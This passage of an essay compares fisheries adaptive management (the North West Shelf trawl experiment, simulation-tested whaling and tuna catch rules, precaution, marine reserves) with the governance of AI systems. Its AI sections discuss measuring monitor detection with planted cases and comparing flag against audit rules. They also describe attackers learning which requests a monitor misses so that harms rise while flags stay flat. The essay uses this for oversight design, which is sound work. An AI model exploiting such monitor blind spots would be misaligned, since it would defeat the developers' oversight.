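More uncertainty did not always justify a bolder experiment. In a simpler version of the problem, where only the size of the unfished stock was in doubt, very light fishing was worthwhile only when the uncertainty was intermediate. They generally advised fishing less than the best estimate suggests when a stock's productivity is uncertain, unless that estimate is very high. For Fraser salmon, catching fewer fish was both the informative action and the cautious one. Their calculations assumed that managers could count the fish and control the fleet, but many managers cannot.

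### The North West Shelf experiment

Australian managers tried a much larger deliberate experiment on the North West Shelf, off the country's tropical coast. Taiwanese trawlers had worked there since 1972. In *Application of an experimental approach to management of a tropical multispecies fishery*, Sainsbury (1991) compared research surveys from 1962 to 1983 and found that the total weight of fish had stayed about the same. But emperors and snappers had fallen from 40–60% of that weight to about 10%, while threadfin breams and lizardfish had risen from about 10% to about 25%.

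This mattered little to the Taiwanese fleet, because emperors, snappers and breams fetched similar prices in Taiwan. But Australian fishers, who had begun setting traps on the shelf in 1984, depended on emperors and snappers. Managers had to decide whether the old mix of fish could return, and whether finding out was worth risking the AU$0.5 million a year in fees that Australia earned from the trawlers.

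One clue was that trawlers had brought up large amounts of sponge in the early years and much less later. In 1983 researchers fixed a camera to a trawl net and photographed the seabed ahead of it. Emperors appeared in 2.1% of the pictures that showed large sponges or similar animals, and in 0.3% of the others.

Sainsbury set out four explanations that fitted the records. For each one, the table shows the present value of what a trap fishery could earn if it succeeded and fished at the best of the rates he compared. Where there are two figures, they come from two versions of the same explanation.

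| Explanation | Why the mix of fish changed | Value of trap fishery (AU$ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Separate populations | Each group depends only on its own numbers, and emperors and snappers replace themselves slowly | 57 |
| Breams and lizardfish released | Emperors and snappers used to keep the other two groups down | 57 |
| Emperors and snappers suppressed | Breams and lizardfish now keep emperors and snappers down | 54 or 85 |
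| Lost habitat | Trawl nets removed the sponges that emperors and snappers live among | 137 or 149 |

He gave each explanation the same starting probability, 25%, and planned to update these probabilities with Bayes' rule as surveys came in. He illustrated this with a coin that has a 75% chance of being fair and a 25% chance of being biased to land heads 80% of the time. Three heads in a row lower the chance that the coin is fair from 75% to 42%.

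The same moderate level of trapping was best under every explanation except lost habitat, where trapping three times as hard was best. Finding out which of the other three explanations was true would not have changed any decision.

Sainsbury then compared the expected value of several policies, allowing for a 50% chance that a trap fishery would fail to grow on such a remote coast. Continuing to license the trawlers was worth about AU$10 million, and switching to traps at once was worth 35.4 million. Trawling and surveying the fish for five more years before choosing was worth 35.6 million. This passive option was worth barely more than switching at once, because continued trawling gave scientists little chance to recognise the habitat explanation and no chance to see whether a trap fishery would grow.

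Stopping all trawling, with two years of no fishing followed by three years of trapping, was worth 37.4 million. Doing this on half of the shelf while trawling continued on the other half was worth 40.6 million, the highest of all. Experiments shorter than about five years too often led to the wrong explanation, and after about 15 years the extra certainty usually cost more than it was worth.

The state government favoured the plan, while federal managers at first found the existing arrangements acceptable. Together they closed one area to foreign trawlers in 1985 and another in 1987, and left a third open. Sainsbury acknowledges that nobody formally adopted adaptive management as policy and that the closures also had other motives. Fish increased in the closed areas, and in 1988 Australian trawlers moved in to catch them, which he had not anticipated in his analysis. Managers then kept those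 boats out of the western part to preserve some untrawled ground.

Sainsbury and colleagues report that by 1991 the experiment had distinguished between the explanations and earned more than expected. Seabed animals and the fish associated with them had both increased, as the lost-habitat explanation predicted, so that explanation was now more probable than it had been under the even split of 1985. Managers adopted a patchwork of areas open and closed to trawling, and the zones they drew for the Australian trawl fishery in the late 1990s were very similar to the experiment's.

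### The shelf 25 years later

The experiment was too short to show whether the seabed would recover fully. In 2017 a research ship returned to sample 100 sites, chosen to cover different combinations of past and recent trawling, using the same kind of net with a camera fixed to it. *Long-term recovery of trawled marine communities* (Keesing, Althaus and colleagues, 2021) compared the results with the earlier surveys.

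Sponges were about as dense in 2017 as in neighbouring places in 1963, and denser than in 1995–97. In the older surveys, heavily trawled places had fewer seabed animals, but by 2017 that pattern had disappeared. Simulations of all trawling since 1959 suggested that the fleets had removed between 5% and 35% of these animals across the region, depending on the type of animal and the assumptions. They also suggested that numbers had returned to within a few percent of the original level. Fish had increased widely, especially species that live among sponges and corals.

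Results in some areas were unexpected. Fish increased significantly in one area where trawling remained relatively heavy, but not in one closed to trawling since 1998. Keesing and colleagues think the closed area never had much good habitat. In the far west, most kinds of fish declined even though much of that area lies in a marine park, and the researchers could not explain why.

These results are good evidence that the seabed can recover and that the policy met its aims. They are weaker evidence for the habitat explanation on its own, because the boats were also catching fewer fish, which would have raised fish numbers anyway. Managers did not choose the closed areas at random, and the areas differed before the closures. Sainsbury also co-authored the follow-up.

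The shelf was an unusually good place to experiment. Sainsbury points out that the existing fishery earned little, its boats could fish elsewhere, the fish responded quickly and managers had close control. He thought closures on this scale would be impossible or unjustified in many fisheries, and most experiments planned elsewhere were never carried out. His simple models also assumed that the underlying rules stayed the same, so they could not show how long the lessons would remain valid.

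### Reinforcement learning and adaptive management

Reinforcement learning, in which an AI program learns from rewards, involves a similar trade-off. The program has to divide its attempts between the action that has worked best so far (exploitation) and others that might turn out better (exploration).

Chapman, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging adaptive management and reinforcement learning for more robust decisions*, propose using such programs to help manage the environment. Their subject is AI as a tool for managers, not how to oversee AI. Their starting point is that the mathematics of adaptive management becomes unworkable in realistic cases, as it did for Walters and Hilborn. On the Tallapoosa River in the southern US, scientists spent about a decade studying how releases from a dam affected wildlife, but their calculation had to reduce the river to three states and four patterns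 of flow. US managers have set duck-hunting rules adaptively since 1995, and climate change is now undermining the population models they use. Chapman and colleagues classify the learning as passive in both programmes and in one proposed for horseshoe crabs in Delaware Bay.

The methods that interest them most are "model-free", meaning the program learns what to do in each situation without first working out how the system behaves. These methods can learn from simulations, historical records or real decisions. One design learned to play 49 Atari video games and matched a professional human player on most of them.

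That success took millions of decisions, while a salmon manager makes one per generation. The program would therefore have to practise in a simulator, and whoever builds the simulator must decide how many fish return from 200,000 spawners. If the simulator assumes the river is always full, the program will never learn that letting every fish spawn is worth trying. Historical records can't settle the number either, because they contain no generation with 200,000 spawners. Chapman and colleagues name evaluating untried policies as a key challenge. Training on many simulators, each based on a different explanation, would help only if the true explanation is among them.

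They also criticise research that stops at prediction, such as warnings that an ecosystem is close to collapse, because managers cannot tell from a warning what to do. Participants in the NIST workshops on AI monitoring made the same complaint about flags with no planned response.

### Why iterative deployment is mostly passive

AI developers often call their approach iterative deployment. They release a system, watch how people use it and make changes. In 2019, OpenAI released its text-generating system GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, starting with the smallest. Because each version became available to everyone at once, there was no comparable group without it. Any change in misuse could have come from the larger version, from publicity or from people having had more time to find uses.

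In fisheries, passive managers learn about alternatives mainly from mistakes and outside events. Sainsbury gives the example of the North Sea, where fishing fell sharply during the First World War and stocks grew, showing that they had been overfished. OpenAI similarly learned about the gap in its monitoring from the Hugging Face incident.

Large amounts of data do not solve this problem. Experienced users of Claude Code are more likely to let it act without approval, so comparing accidents in sessions with and without approval would also mean comparing experts with beginners. An expert who lets the agent run freely may have fewer accidents than a beginner who approves every action, but this would not show that approval is useless.

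### Designing probes for AI systems

Developers can avoid this confusion by choosing at random who gets what, as web companies already do when they test new features. The AI designs described here are inferred from the logic of the fisheries experiments.

Suppose a developer wants to know whether an AI agent can safely send emails without asking the user first. Users may be catching real mistakes when they approve each message, or they may be approving everything without reading it. While approval is required, a low accident rate is consistent with both explanations. The developer could make approval optional for a random group of consenting users and compare their accidents with those of everyone else. The trial is worth running only if the result would change what the developer does.

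The size of the trial depends on how rare the harm is. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two small rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

*n = 7.84 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²*

sessions. If removing approval doubles accidents from 10 to 20 per 100,000 sessions, each group needs about 235,000 sessions, and the trial itself causes about 24 extra accidents. If the rate doubles from one to two per million, each group needs about 23.5 million sessions. Where a single accident would be a disaster, this kind of trial is no use at all.

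It also matters whether an experiment loosens or tightens controls. Walters and Hilborn's salmon managers could learn by catching less, but a developer who wants to learn about wider permissions has to grant them to someone. Trials of additional safeguards are easier to justify, because one group keeps the existing protection and the other gets more.

In such a trial, the number of flagged incidents is a poor measure of success, since a more sensitive monitor will flag more even if the amount of harm is the same. Reviewers should instead check a random sample from each group without knowing which group it came from. Attackers can also distort the comparison, because someone blocked on a well-protected account may open another that falls in the comparison group, which adds harm there and makes the safeguard look better than it is. Sainsbury's calculation for a divided shelf assumed that the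 two halves were isolated from each other. An AI developer can get closer to that isolation by assigning whole organisations to one group or the other.

Developers can measure how much a monitor misses by planting test cases, much as fisheries scientists tag fish, release them and count the tags in the catch. If the fleet catches 30 of 100 tagged fish, it has probably taken about 30% of the stock. A developer can hide 200 invented examples of harmful behaviour among the conversations that a monitor checks. If the monitor flags 150 of them, it catches about 75%. If it also flags 30 real cases, there were probably about 40 in total, of which it missed 10.

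With 200 planted cases, the true detection rate could easily be from 69% to 81%, so the real total would be between about 37 and 43. A larger risk is that the planted cases are easier to spot than the real ones, just as a tagging study gives a wrong estimate if scientists tag only the fish closest to port. People who invent test cases tend to base them on harms they already know about, so the 75% detection rate may not apply to a new kind of harm. Still, planted cases expose no users to extra danger, and they could also serve as a separate check on the graders in the OpenAI forecasting study by Williams and colleagues.

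### Proposals for adaptive AI governance

In *Generative AI Needs Adaptive Governance* (2024), Anka Reuel and Trond Arne Undheim argue that governments should learn as they regulate and develop rules alongside the technology, because fixed requirements for disclosure, registration and risk management may become outdated. They acknowledge that this approach has risks, including weak oversight, uncertainty about the rules and capture of regulators by the companies they regulate.

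Revising a rule after seeing its effects is passive adaptive management. This is better than never revising the rule, but if every company follows the same one, regulators cannot easily separate its effects from those of other changes that year. An active version would introduce a requirement for some companies or uses before others, preferably in a random order, and compare the results. Companies would have reason to object to unequal treatment, and if only a few build the most capable systems, there may be too few to compare.

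The EU's AI Act comes closer to this with regulatory sandboxes, in which companies develop and test AI systems under official supervision before putting them on the market. One stated purpose of the sandboxes is to help regulators learn, but the Act does not require anyone to compare rival rules in them. A regulator could do so by asking similar applicants to use different safeguards and publishing the results, including cases where the stricter safeguard made no difference.

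## Fixing a rule in advance and testing it in simulation

A sandbox that compares rival safeguards, like the closures on the North West Shelf, can help show which explanation is right. Fisheries managers often cannot afford the experiment or wait for its result. Management strategy evaluation lets them set catches without knowing which explanation is right. Scientists look for a simple rule that gives acceptable results under every plausible model of the stock, rather than for the true model. Managers agree to follow the rule before they know what quota it will produce.

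Kirkwood and Smith's *Assessing the precautionary nature of fishery management strategies* divides a strategy into data, a method of analysing the data, and a decision rule that turns the result into a quota or other restriction. Most of the effort in fisheries science has gone into the method of analysis. Management strategy evaluation tests all three together, because a cautious rule can still do badly if the data are poor.

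### How the test works

Nobody can try five rules on the same stock, so scientists try them on simulated ones:

1. Managers state their aims as quantities, such as the chance that the stock falls below 20% of its unfished size.
2. Scientists write several computer versions of the fishery, called operating models. Each is a possible reality, and most are far more complex than the assessment model, so that they can show what happens when its assumptions fail.
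3. For each simulated year, the program produces the data that scientists would have collected, errors included. The rule has to work from these data, without the true size of the simulated stock.
4. The program applies the rule, removes the resulting catch from the simulated stock and moves on to the next year.
5. After many years and many repetitions, scientists score each rule on catch, risk and the stability of the quota.
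6. Managers choose a rule from the scores and commit themselves to it.

A simulation could compare two rules for the stock from the earlier example, which has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes. One rule sets the quota at 20% of the surveyed stock and the other at 15%. The best estimate of the growth rate *r* is 0.4, but it may be 0.3, and the survey may overstate the stock by half. If the fleet takes a share *h* of the actual stock each year, the stock settles at 1,000 × (1 − *h/r*) tonnes. When the survey reads 50% too high, the 20% rule takes 30% of the actual stock.

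| Simulated reality | Stock under the 20% rule (tonnes) | Yearly catch under the 20% rule | Stock under the 15% rule | Yearly catch under the 15% rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *r* = 0.4, accurate survey | 500 | 100 | 625 | 94 |
| *r* = 0.3, accurate survey | 333 | 67 | 500 | 75 |
| *r* = 0.4, survey 50% too high | 250 | 75 | 438 | 98 |
| *r* = 0.3, survey 50% too high | 0 | 0 | 250 | 56 |

If the manager's estimates are right, the 20% rule is the best possible one, but it yields only 6 tonnes a year more than the 15% rule. In the other three rows it yields less than the 15% rule, and in the last it destroys the stock. If those three rows were equally likely, the manager would have to be more than 82% sure that the estimates were right for the 20% rule to give the larger expected catch.

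### The whaling procedure

Scientists at the International Whaling Commission developed the method. Until the early 1980s the Commission set catch limits much as fisheries managers did, from the best estimates of each stock's size and productivity. Its scientists had long been unable to agree on those estimates, and Kirkwood and Smith count this among the major reasons the Commission decided in 1982 on a moratorium on commercial whaling. Its scientific committee then spent years on a Revised Management Procedure that would work despite such disagreements.

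The Commission wanted stable catch limits, an acceptably low risk of a stock falling below 54% of carrying capacity, and the highest continuing catch. A procedure had to meet the limit on risk before the committee considered the size of its catches, and it had to set a catch of zero for any stock it estimated to be below 54%. The committee therefore judged risk largely by how often a procedure mistakenly allowed whaling on stocks below that level.

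Five candidate procedures competed. In each trial a procedure managed a simulated whale population for 100 years, and the committee repeated every scenario at least 100 times. In the mild scenarios the counts of whales were unbiased and the population grew in the conventional way. The harsher ones, called robustness trials, included these problems:

- The population grew differently from what the procedure assumed, or its productivity rose and fell in cycles.
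- The counts were too high or too low, and the size of that bias changed over time.
- Counts were rare or imprecise.
- The record of past catches was wrong.
- Epidemics struck from time to time.
- The environment deteriorated, so that both carrying capacity and productivity declined.

The committee also ran trials that combined the factors that had mattered most individually. For each trial it recorded the lowest population, the total catch, the average catch near the end and how much the catch limits changed from year to year. It also compared how long a depleted stock took to recover with how long it would have taken without any whaling. A procedure might allow a catch from a stock below the 54% line that was too small to delay recovery much.

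All five procedures performed satisfactorily. Most did well in the mild scenarios, and they differed much more when the data or the whales departed from the usual assumptions. Kirkwood and Smith conclude that nobody can tell how cautious a strategy really is from its aims and design alone. Justin Cooke's procedure performed best. It used a simplified growth model and automatically lowered the catch limit when the estimates were less precise. The committee found that more realistic models did not necessarily do better.

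The Commission accepted the finished specification in its *Resolution 1994-5* (1994). Hammond and Donovan (2024) report that the work took eight years and that the Commission had adopted the procedure but not implemented it. *Simulation trials for a re-tuned Catch Limit Algorithm* (Aldrin, Huseby and Schweder, 2006) reports that Norway applied the procedure's central algorithm to minke whales. The Fisheries Agency of Japan calculates its own catch limits in line with the procedure. Simulation could help governments agree on how to calculate a safe catch, but not on whether anyone should hunt whales.

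### Southern bluefin tuna

The countries that fish for southern bluefin tuna, by contrast, all wanted to keep fishing. *Developing a management procedure robust to uncertainty for southern bluefin tuna* (Kurota, Hiramatsu and colleagues, 2010) describes almost a decade in which the Commission for the Conservation of Southern Bluefin Tuna (CCSBT) struggled to agree on a quota because the stock assessments were so uncertain. In 2002 the commission began developing a rule for setting the quota instead, and in 2011 its scientists recommended the result, the Bali Procedure.

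The CCSBT reports that the spawning stock grew from about 5% of its original size in 2010 to about 20% in 2020 under that rule. Its later scientific reports use a different measure of breeding capacity and put the low point at 10% in 2009, so the stock may have doubled rather than quadrupled. No second stock went without a rule, so the recovery cannot show that the rule did better than careful negotiation would have, although negotiation had already failed for most of a decade.

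Since 2021 the CCSBT has used a successor, the Cape Town Procedure, which relies on three sources of data. Scientists estimate the number of two-year-old fish by taking tissue samples from live fish and looking for the same DNA in later catches. They estimate the number of adults by counting close relatives among the fish they sample, since relatives turn up more often when few adults are breeding. The third source is the catch rate of Japanese longline boats. The rule sets the quota for three years at a time, and its designers tuned it to give a 50% chance of reaching 30% of the original spawning stock by 2035.

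The quota can change by at most 3,000 tonnes at each step. Such caps protect boat owners from sudden losses, but Kirkwood and Smith warn that the caps can make the response to a declining stock too slow. The largest possible cut from the 2024–2026 quota of 20,647 tonnes would have been about 15%, with no further cut for another three years.

For cases like this, CCSBT's *Metarules for the Cape Town Procedure* require scientists to check every year for "exceptional circumstances", such as a data point outside the simulated range, missing data, or important new knowledge about the fish. If they find any, they judge how serious the problem is and may recommend a different quota. The metarules expressly rule out "tinkering", meaning small adjustments to a number that somebody dislikes.

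The scientists had to use this provision in 2025. According to CCSBT's *Chairman's report of the Thirtieth Meeting of the Extended Scientific Committee* (2025), the committee declared an exceptional circumstance because budget constraints had reduced the genetic tagging of young fish. *Impacts of changes to the gene-tagging program* (2025) reports that tagging had itself replaced an aerial survey, which the CCSBT cancelled after earlier funding decisions. The catch-rate data were also getting sparser. Japanese boats now fish in fewer places and seasons, so scientists have to fill larger gaps by statistical estimation.

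Two national teams disagreed about how much this mattered. An Australian paper, *Evaluation of exceptional circumstances* (2025), judged the recent catch rate to be on or near the edge of what the simulations had covered, and found that this catch rate was the main reason for the recommended rise in the quota. Takahashi and Itoh's *A check of operating model predictions* (2025) found all the data within the expected range. The committee recommended the largest rise the rule allows, to 23,647 tonnes a year for 2027–2029. In 2026 the committee declared the newest catch rate exceptionally high but considered the risk low, and the CCSBT kept the quota.

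The 2026 assessment supports that decision. The CCSBT puts the stock at 28% of its original breeding capacity and the fishing rate at about 55% of the rate that would produce maximum sustainable yield. However, exceptional circumstances did not lead the scientists to change the rule's quota in any of the cases that the metarules describe, or in 2025 or 2026. The rule may have worked well in those circumstances, but the provision may also be a weaker check than it looks, because scientists can always ask for another year of data.

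The rule has narrowed the political dispute. Mongabay's *Indonesia falls short in bid to increase its share* (2025) reports that the countries now argue mainly about how to divide the catch, not how large it should be.

### Hilborn's forecast

Ray Hilborn, who had worked on the Fraser River salmon calculations, expected most fisheries to go this way. In *The state of the art in stock assessment* (2003), he predicted that managers would stop running a complex model each year to set the quota. They would instead follow rules that used the data directly, or very simple models, and scientists would keep the complex models for testing those rules. He thought the complex models had become black boxes that few people could run or explain, and that they took up effort that should have gone into collecting data and learning about the fish.

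He was right about the direction, especially for tuna, but the change has been slow. By 2014, South African managers had routinely used simulation-tested procedures in their major fisheries for about 20 years (Punt 2014). Butterworth describes adoption elsewhere as slow but steady and cites a 2006 list of 17 resources. In January 2026, ISSF's *The state of global tuna sustainability in 2026* reported that agreed rules were increasingly replacing yearly political negotiation, although many were incomplete or not yet operating. The most mature rule in the western Pacific is the one for skipjack tuna, according to the regional commission (WCPFC 2026).

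In September 2026, countries agreed on a harvest rule for Pacific bluefin tuna, which had fallen to 2.6% of its historic population. De Augustinis (2026), in *Pacific bluefin tuna will get some help as countries agree to new harvest strategy*, reports that the rule took ten years of research and mediation. The rule allows slightly larger catches now and cuts them automatically if the stock declines again. At the same meeting, the eastern Pacific commission failed to agree on a rule for bigeye, yellowfin and skipjack. Ligaiula (2026), in *WCPFC23 adopts new management rules for Pacific bluefin tuna*, reports that the western commission has since adopted an identical interim procedure for bluefin, and that both commissions will apply it from 1 January 2027.

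US managers, by contrast, still rely on regular stock assessments to set quotas. The tuna commission has also kept its complex model. It runs a full assessment about every three years to check whether the rule is still working, which is close to the role Hilborn had in mind.

### When the simulations leave something out

Simulation can show that a rule is robust only to the realities its designers tested. Kirkwood and Smith accept that someone can almost always think of a reality that would defeat a rule, so the designers have to decide which ones are credible. Kirkwood and Smith cite a ranking by Punt and Smith that gives most weight to explanations supported by data from the same stock, then to those supported by data from similar species, and so on down to theory alone. This still leaves room for judgement. The whaling committee's trials were unusually broad, yet Martien, Gregovich and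 Punt point out in *Defining the appropriate 'Unit-To-Conserve' under the International Whaling Commission's Revised Management Procedure* that none of them covered a range of rates at which whales move between populations.

The simulated realities chosen for testing can also decide which rule wins. *Pretty Darn Good Control* (Montealegre-Mora, Lapeyrolerie and colleagues, 2023) compared two traditional rules, one that takes a fixed share of the fish and one that takes every fish above a set stock size and none below it. The rule with the set stock size did much better in a simulation with one species, but the fixed share did better in a simulation with three species, two of them fished. In the three-species simulation, a rule learned by a machine-learning program beat both, and it kept its lead when the growth rate of one species drifted over time. However, such a rule is hard to explain,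 and the simulations assumed that managers could measure the stock perfectly.

Rochet and Rice (2009), in *Simulation-based management strategy evaluation*, make a broader criticism. They see no agreed way to choose or weight the simulated realities, and they object to averaging the results. If the stock never collapses in one simulation and collapses 40% of the time in an equally weighted one, the average risk is 20%, which matches neither simulation. They also distrust estimates of rare disasters, which depend on the extremes of a distribution, where scientists have the fewest observations. Kraak, Kelly and colleagues (2010), in *On scientists' discomfort in fisheries advisory science*, worry that policymakers use the false certainty of such figures as an alibi.

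Butterworth, Bentley and colleagues (2010), in *Purported flaws in management strategy evaluation*, reply that the method mainly compares rules and does not try to measure absolute risk. This answers much of the criticism, because the 15% rule in the example above is safer than the 20% rule in every row, however the rows are weighted. It does not answer all of it, because managers also use absolute figures, such as the Cape Town Procedure's 50% chance of reaching its target. That figure, however, lies in the middle of the distribution, where simulations are more reliable than at the extremes.

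The two sides also disagree about whether scientists should adjust the advice every year. Butterworth and colleagues think that doing so risks following random noise, and that scientists should save their judgement for reviews every few years. The cod stock south of Newfoundland shows what can happen between reviews. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Subdivision 3Ps Atlantic Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment in 2025* (2026) applies a rule that managers have used since the 2023/24 season, which gives a maximum catch of 1,465 tonnes for 2026. But scientists had since corrected the fish weights in their model to include the smaller cod near the coast. This lowered the estimate of the stock to 40% of the level below which managers consider it in critical condition. The simulations had not covered stocks smaller than that, so nobody knows how the rule would perform on them.

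The rule also multiplies a fixed fishing rate by the estimated size of the stock, and the scientists think that estimate is still too high. They expect a catch of 1,465 tonnes to exceed the rebuilding plan's limit on the fishing rate. They advised keeping catches as low as possible and reviewing the plan and the rule. The plan lets managers set a quota below the rule's figure, so the rule does not force them to overfish. But a manager who followed the rule only because it had been tested would be relying on evidence that no longer applied.

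### Flags or audits: a worked example for AI

Some researchers want regulators to test AI rules in the same way. Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, proposes simulating regulations and companies' responses to them before adopting the regulations. For example, companies may redesign products to fall outside a regulated category and move the harm somewhere less visible. Paz values such simulations more for exposing unintended effects than for making predictions. The example below applies the idea to a single developer, using invented numbers.

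Suppose a deployed AI system causes 100 harms a month in 100,000 sessions. A monitor catches 80% of them, so it raises 80 flags. The developer considers two rules for deciding how much freedom the system should have:

- Under the flag rule, the developer restricts the system after a month with 120 or more flags and widens its permissions after a month with 50 or fewer.
- Under the audit rule, reviewers read 10,000 sessions chosen at random each month, about 10 of which contain a harm. The developer restricts the system if they find 16 or more, and widens its permissions if they find four or fewer.

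Now suppose attackers discover which requests the monitor misses and share them. Harms double to 200, and the monitor's detection rate falls to 40%. The monitor still raises 80 flags, so under the flag rule the developer does nothing. But the reviewers now find about 20 harms instead of 10. The table adds other scenarios the developer might simulate.

| Simulated reality | True harms | Flags | Average harms found in the audit | Flag rule | Audit rule |
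|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 100 | 80 | 10 | No change | No change |
| Harms double | 200 | 160 | 20 | Restrict | Restrict |
| Harms double and detection halves | 200 | 80 | 20 | No change | Restrict |
| Only detection halves | 100 | 40 | 10 | Widen | No change |
| 100 harms of a new kind that neither the monitor nor the reviewers recognise | 200 | 80 | 10 | No change | No change |

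The flag rule does worst in the fourth row, where the monitor's deterioration would lead the developer to give the system more freedom. The audit rule also makes some mistakes, because the number of harms in a random sample varies. When nothing has changed, the developer would restrict the system needlessly in about 4% of months, or about once every two years. When harms double, the developer would restrict it in the first month 86% of the time and within two months 98%.

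Both rules fail in the last row, which is the AI equivalent of a simulated fishery in which every candidate rule fails. If the monitor and the audit used the same automatic grader, the audit would also miss the increase in the third row.

The audit rule also requires much more reading when harms are rarer. If the same 100 harms were spread over 10 million sessions, reviewers who read 10,000 sessions a month would find a harm about once every ten months. They would have to read a million a month to find as many as before. For very rare and very serious harms, a developer needs a rule that stops the system without waiting for a count. A developer could still use both flags and audits, much as the tuna commission uses genetic tagging alongside catch rates. Staff can act on each flag at once, and the developer can use the audits to decide how widely to deploy the system.

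A developer would need more realistic simulations than this table to test such a rule properly. Some of the simulated traffic could come from the method that Williams and colleagues used at OpenAI, in which a new system responds to old conversations. That method once underestimated a rate by a factor of more than 20, so at least one simulation should have harm exceed the forecast by as much.

The developer would also need a version of the exceptional-circumstances provision. In the example, the monitor raises 80 flags a month and the audit estimate is about 100 harms, so the monitor's detection rate is near 80%. If the average rate over several months fell below 60%, the developer would have to investigate the monitor even if neither rule required a restriction.

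The whaling and southern bluefin rules took eight or nine years to develop, far longer than most AI systems stay in service. A rule based on harms per session, rather than on a particular system, could stay in force across releases. Before each release, the developer would still have to check that the new system's abilities and uses fall within the range the simulations covered. Newfoundland cod left the range covered by their simulations within three years of their rule's adoption.

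## Keeping a margin: precaution, hard limits and closed areas

A rule tested in simulation protects a stock only against the errors its designers thought to simulate. Managers can also set catches well below the estimated limit, or leave part of the stock unfished, so that the fishery survives an error nobody foresaw.

The case for keeping a margin is that overfishing can do much more harm than underfishing. In the earlier simulation, taking 15% of the surveyed stock each year instead of 20% reduced the fleet's catch by 6 tonnes a year if the estimates were right. If the stock grew more slowly than believed and the survey overestimated its size, the 15% rule left 250 tonnes of fish and the 20% rule left none. Where errors can be that large and a lost stock may not come back, the size of the margin matters more than the precision of the estimate.

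### Why agreement comes late

Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters, in *Uncertainty, Resource Exploitation, and Conservation* (1993), argued that managers should not wait for scientists to agree, because agreement usually comes after the damage, if at all. Scientists cannot run controlled experiments on an ocean, so every collapse has several plausible explanations. Natural changes in fish numbers hide the effects of overfishing until they are severe and often irreversible. Scientists also cannot estimate the sustainable catch without a period of lighter fishing, which the industry resists, so fleets usually exceed the best level of fishing before anyone knows what it is.

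State scientists warned early on that the catch in California's sardine fishery could not grow without limit, and asked for a yearly quota. The industry opposed it and found other scientists willing to say that overfishing an open-sea fish was virtually impossible. The stock collapsed, and the argument was still going on in 1993.

Investment makes the problem worse through what Ludwig and colleagues call a ratchet. A run of good years encourages owners to buy boats and build processing plants, and nothing limits this investment. When fish numbers return to normal, jobs and loans depend on the larger catch, so the industry asks for help and the government pays subsidies that keep the boats fishing.

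Ludwig and colleagues therefore advised governments to act before scientists agree, to distrust claims of sustainability and to prefer actions they can reverse. They warned that calls for more research "may be mere delaying tactics". Their claim that people inevitably overexploit resources was too strong, and Hilborn's own 2020 study found that scientifically assessed stocks were growing on average. But fishing pressure on those stocks rose until the mid-1990s before managers cut it, which fits the warning about delay.

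### Limits, targets and the burden of proof

Two years later, governments wrote much of this advice into the UN Fish Stocks Agreement, which covers fish that migrate widely or cross between national waters and the high seas. Under the text in the Centre for International Law's *1995 Fish Stocks Agreement* (1995), countries must be more cautious when information is poor and may not use a lack of information as a reason to postpone action. FAO put the same precautionary approach into its voluntary code of conduct for fisheries that year. IISD, an institute that reports on environmental negotiations, traces the agreement's guidelines on reference points to a working group set up in 1994 and to technical papers from FAO.

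Those guidelines separate two reference points that managers had often treated as one. A limit marks the edge of safe fishing, and the risk of crossing it must be "very low". A target is what managers aim for, and catches must not exceed it on average. The guidelines changed the MSY fishing rate from a target to a limit.

The gap between the target and the limit should depend on how far managers tend to miss the target. Suppose the limit is 20% of the stock a year, and managers take a "very low" chance of exceeding it to mean 5%. If the rate they achieve varies around the target with a standard deviation of 20% of the target, they have to aim for about 15%. If the standard deviation is 40%, they have to aim for about 12%. Worse information therefore leads to a lower catch, which gives the industry a reason to pay for better surveys.

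The agreement also shifted the burden of proof, but only partly. Under the 1955 fisheries agreement, doubt had counted in favour of fishing. The strict precautionary principle would reverse this. *The Precautionary Approach*, a feature article from the US fisheries agency, points out that the principle would allow fishing only where somebody could prove it did no harm. Few fisheries could pass that test. The precautionary approach is a looser version for systems that recover slowly and are hard to control. Under it, managers may restrict fishing without proof of damage, and fishers don't have to prove that they are harmless.

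An instruction to "be cautious" doesn't specify a number, so an official could use it to defend almost any quota. The agreement addresses this by requiring a provisional reference point even when data are poor, if necessary borrowed from a similar, better-known stock. It also requires closer monitoring of the fishery until the provisional point can be replaced. A borrowed number may be wrong, but other people can check and dispute it.

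Another objection is that managers who forbid everything uncertain never learn what would have been safe. Under the Centre for International Law's text, new fisheries should have cautious catch limits until there are enough data to judge the effect of fishing, and then grow gradually where appropriate. Fishing under the initial limits provides those data.

### Closed areas as insurance

A low fishing rate still sets the catch as a share of an estimated stock, so a large enough error in the estimate can use up the margin. A marine reserve instead closes an area to fishing permanently. In *Implementing the Precautionary Principle in Fisheries Management through Marine Reserves* (1998), Lauck, Clark and colleagues argued that conventional management will probably keep failing because some uncertainty about the sea will never go away and managers control catches only loosely. Large reserves hedge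 against this and reduce the need for ever more detailed and expensive assessments.

The earlier example shows the difference. The stock has a carrying capacity of 1,000 tonnes, and its growth rate *r* has fallen to 0.3. One manager takes 15% of the surveyed stock everywhere, while another closes 30% of the habitat and takes 20% of the surveyed stock in the rest. For simplicity, no fish or larvae move into or out of the closed area.

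| Survey reading | Stock under the 15% rule (tonnes) | Yearly catch | Stock with 30% closed | Yearly catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate | 500 | 75 | 533 | 47 |
| 50% too high | 250 | 56 | 300 | 0 |
| Twice the true stock | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |
| Three times the true stock | 0 | 0 | 300 | 0 |

The lower rate protects better against moderate errors, because the fleet catches more and the stock survives. Once the survey estimate reaches twice the true figure, only the closed area still holds fish. The 300 tonnes there remain however wrong the survey is, as long as the fish stay inside and nobody poaches them.

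Rodwell and Roberts (2004), in *Fishing and the impact of marine reserves in a variable environment*, describe simulations in which Lauck and colleagues tried to keep a stock at 60% of carrying capacity for 40 years. That is a demanding target, since the simple Schaefer equation puts the most productive stock at 50%. The chance of meeting it fell sharply once more than 30% of the area was open to fishing. The alternative to such a large closure was to cut the catch to 10% of the stock. In their own simulations, which included bad breeding years and sudden die-offs, Rodwell and Roberts found that closing 20–40% of the area prevented collapse in most cases. A stock that had already fallen to a fifth of its carrying capacity might need 60% or more of the area closed, although managers could reopen some of it after the stock recovered.

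### Results from the Great Barrier Reef

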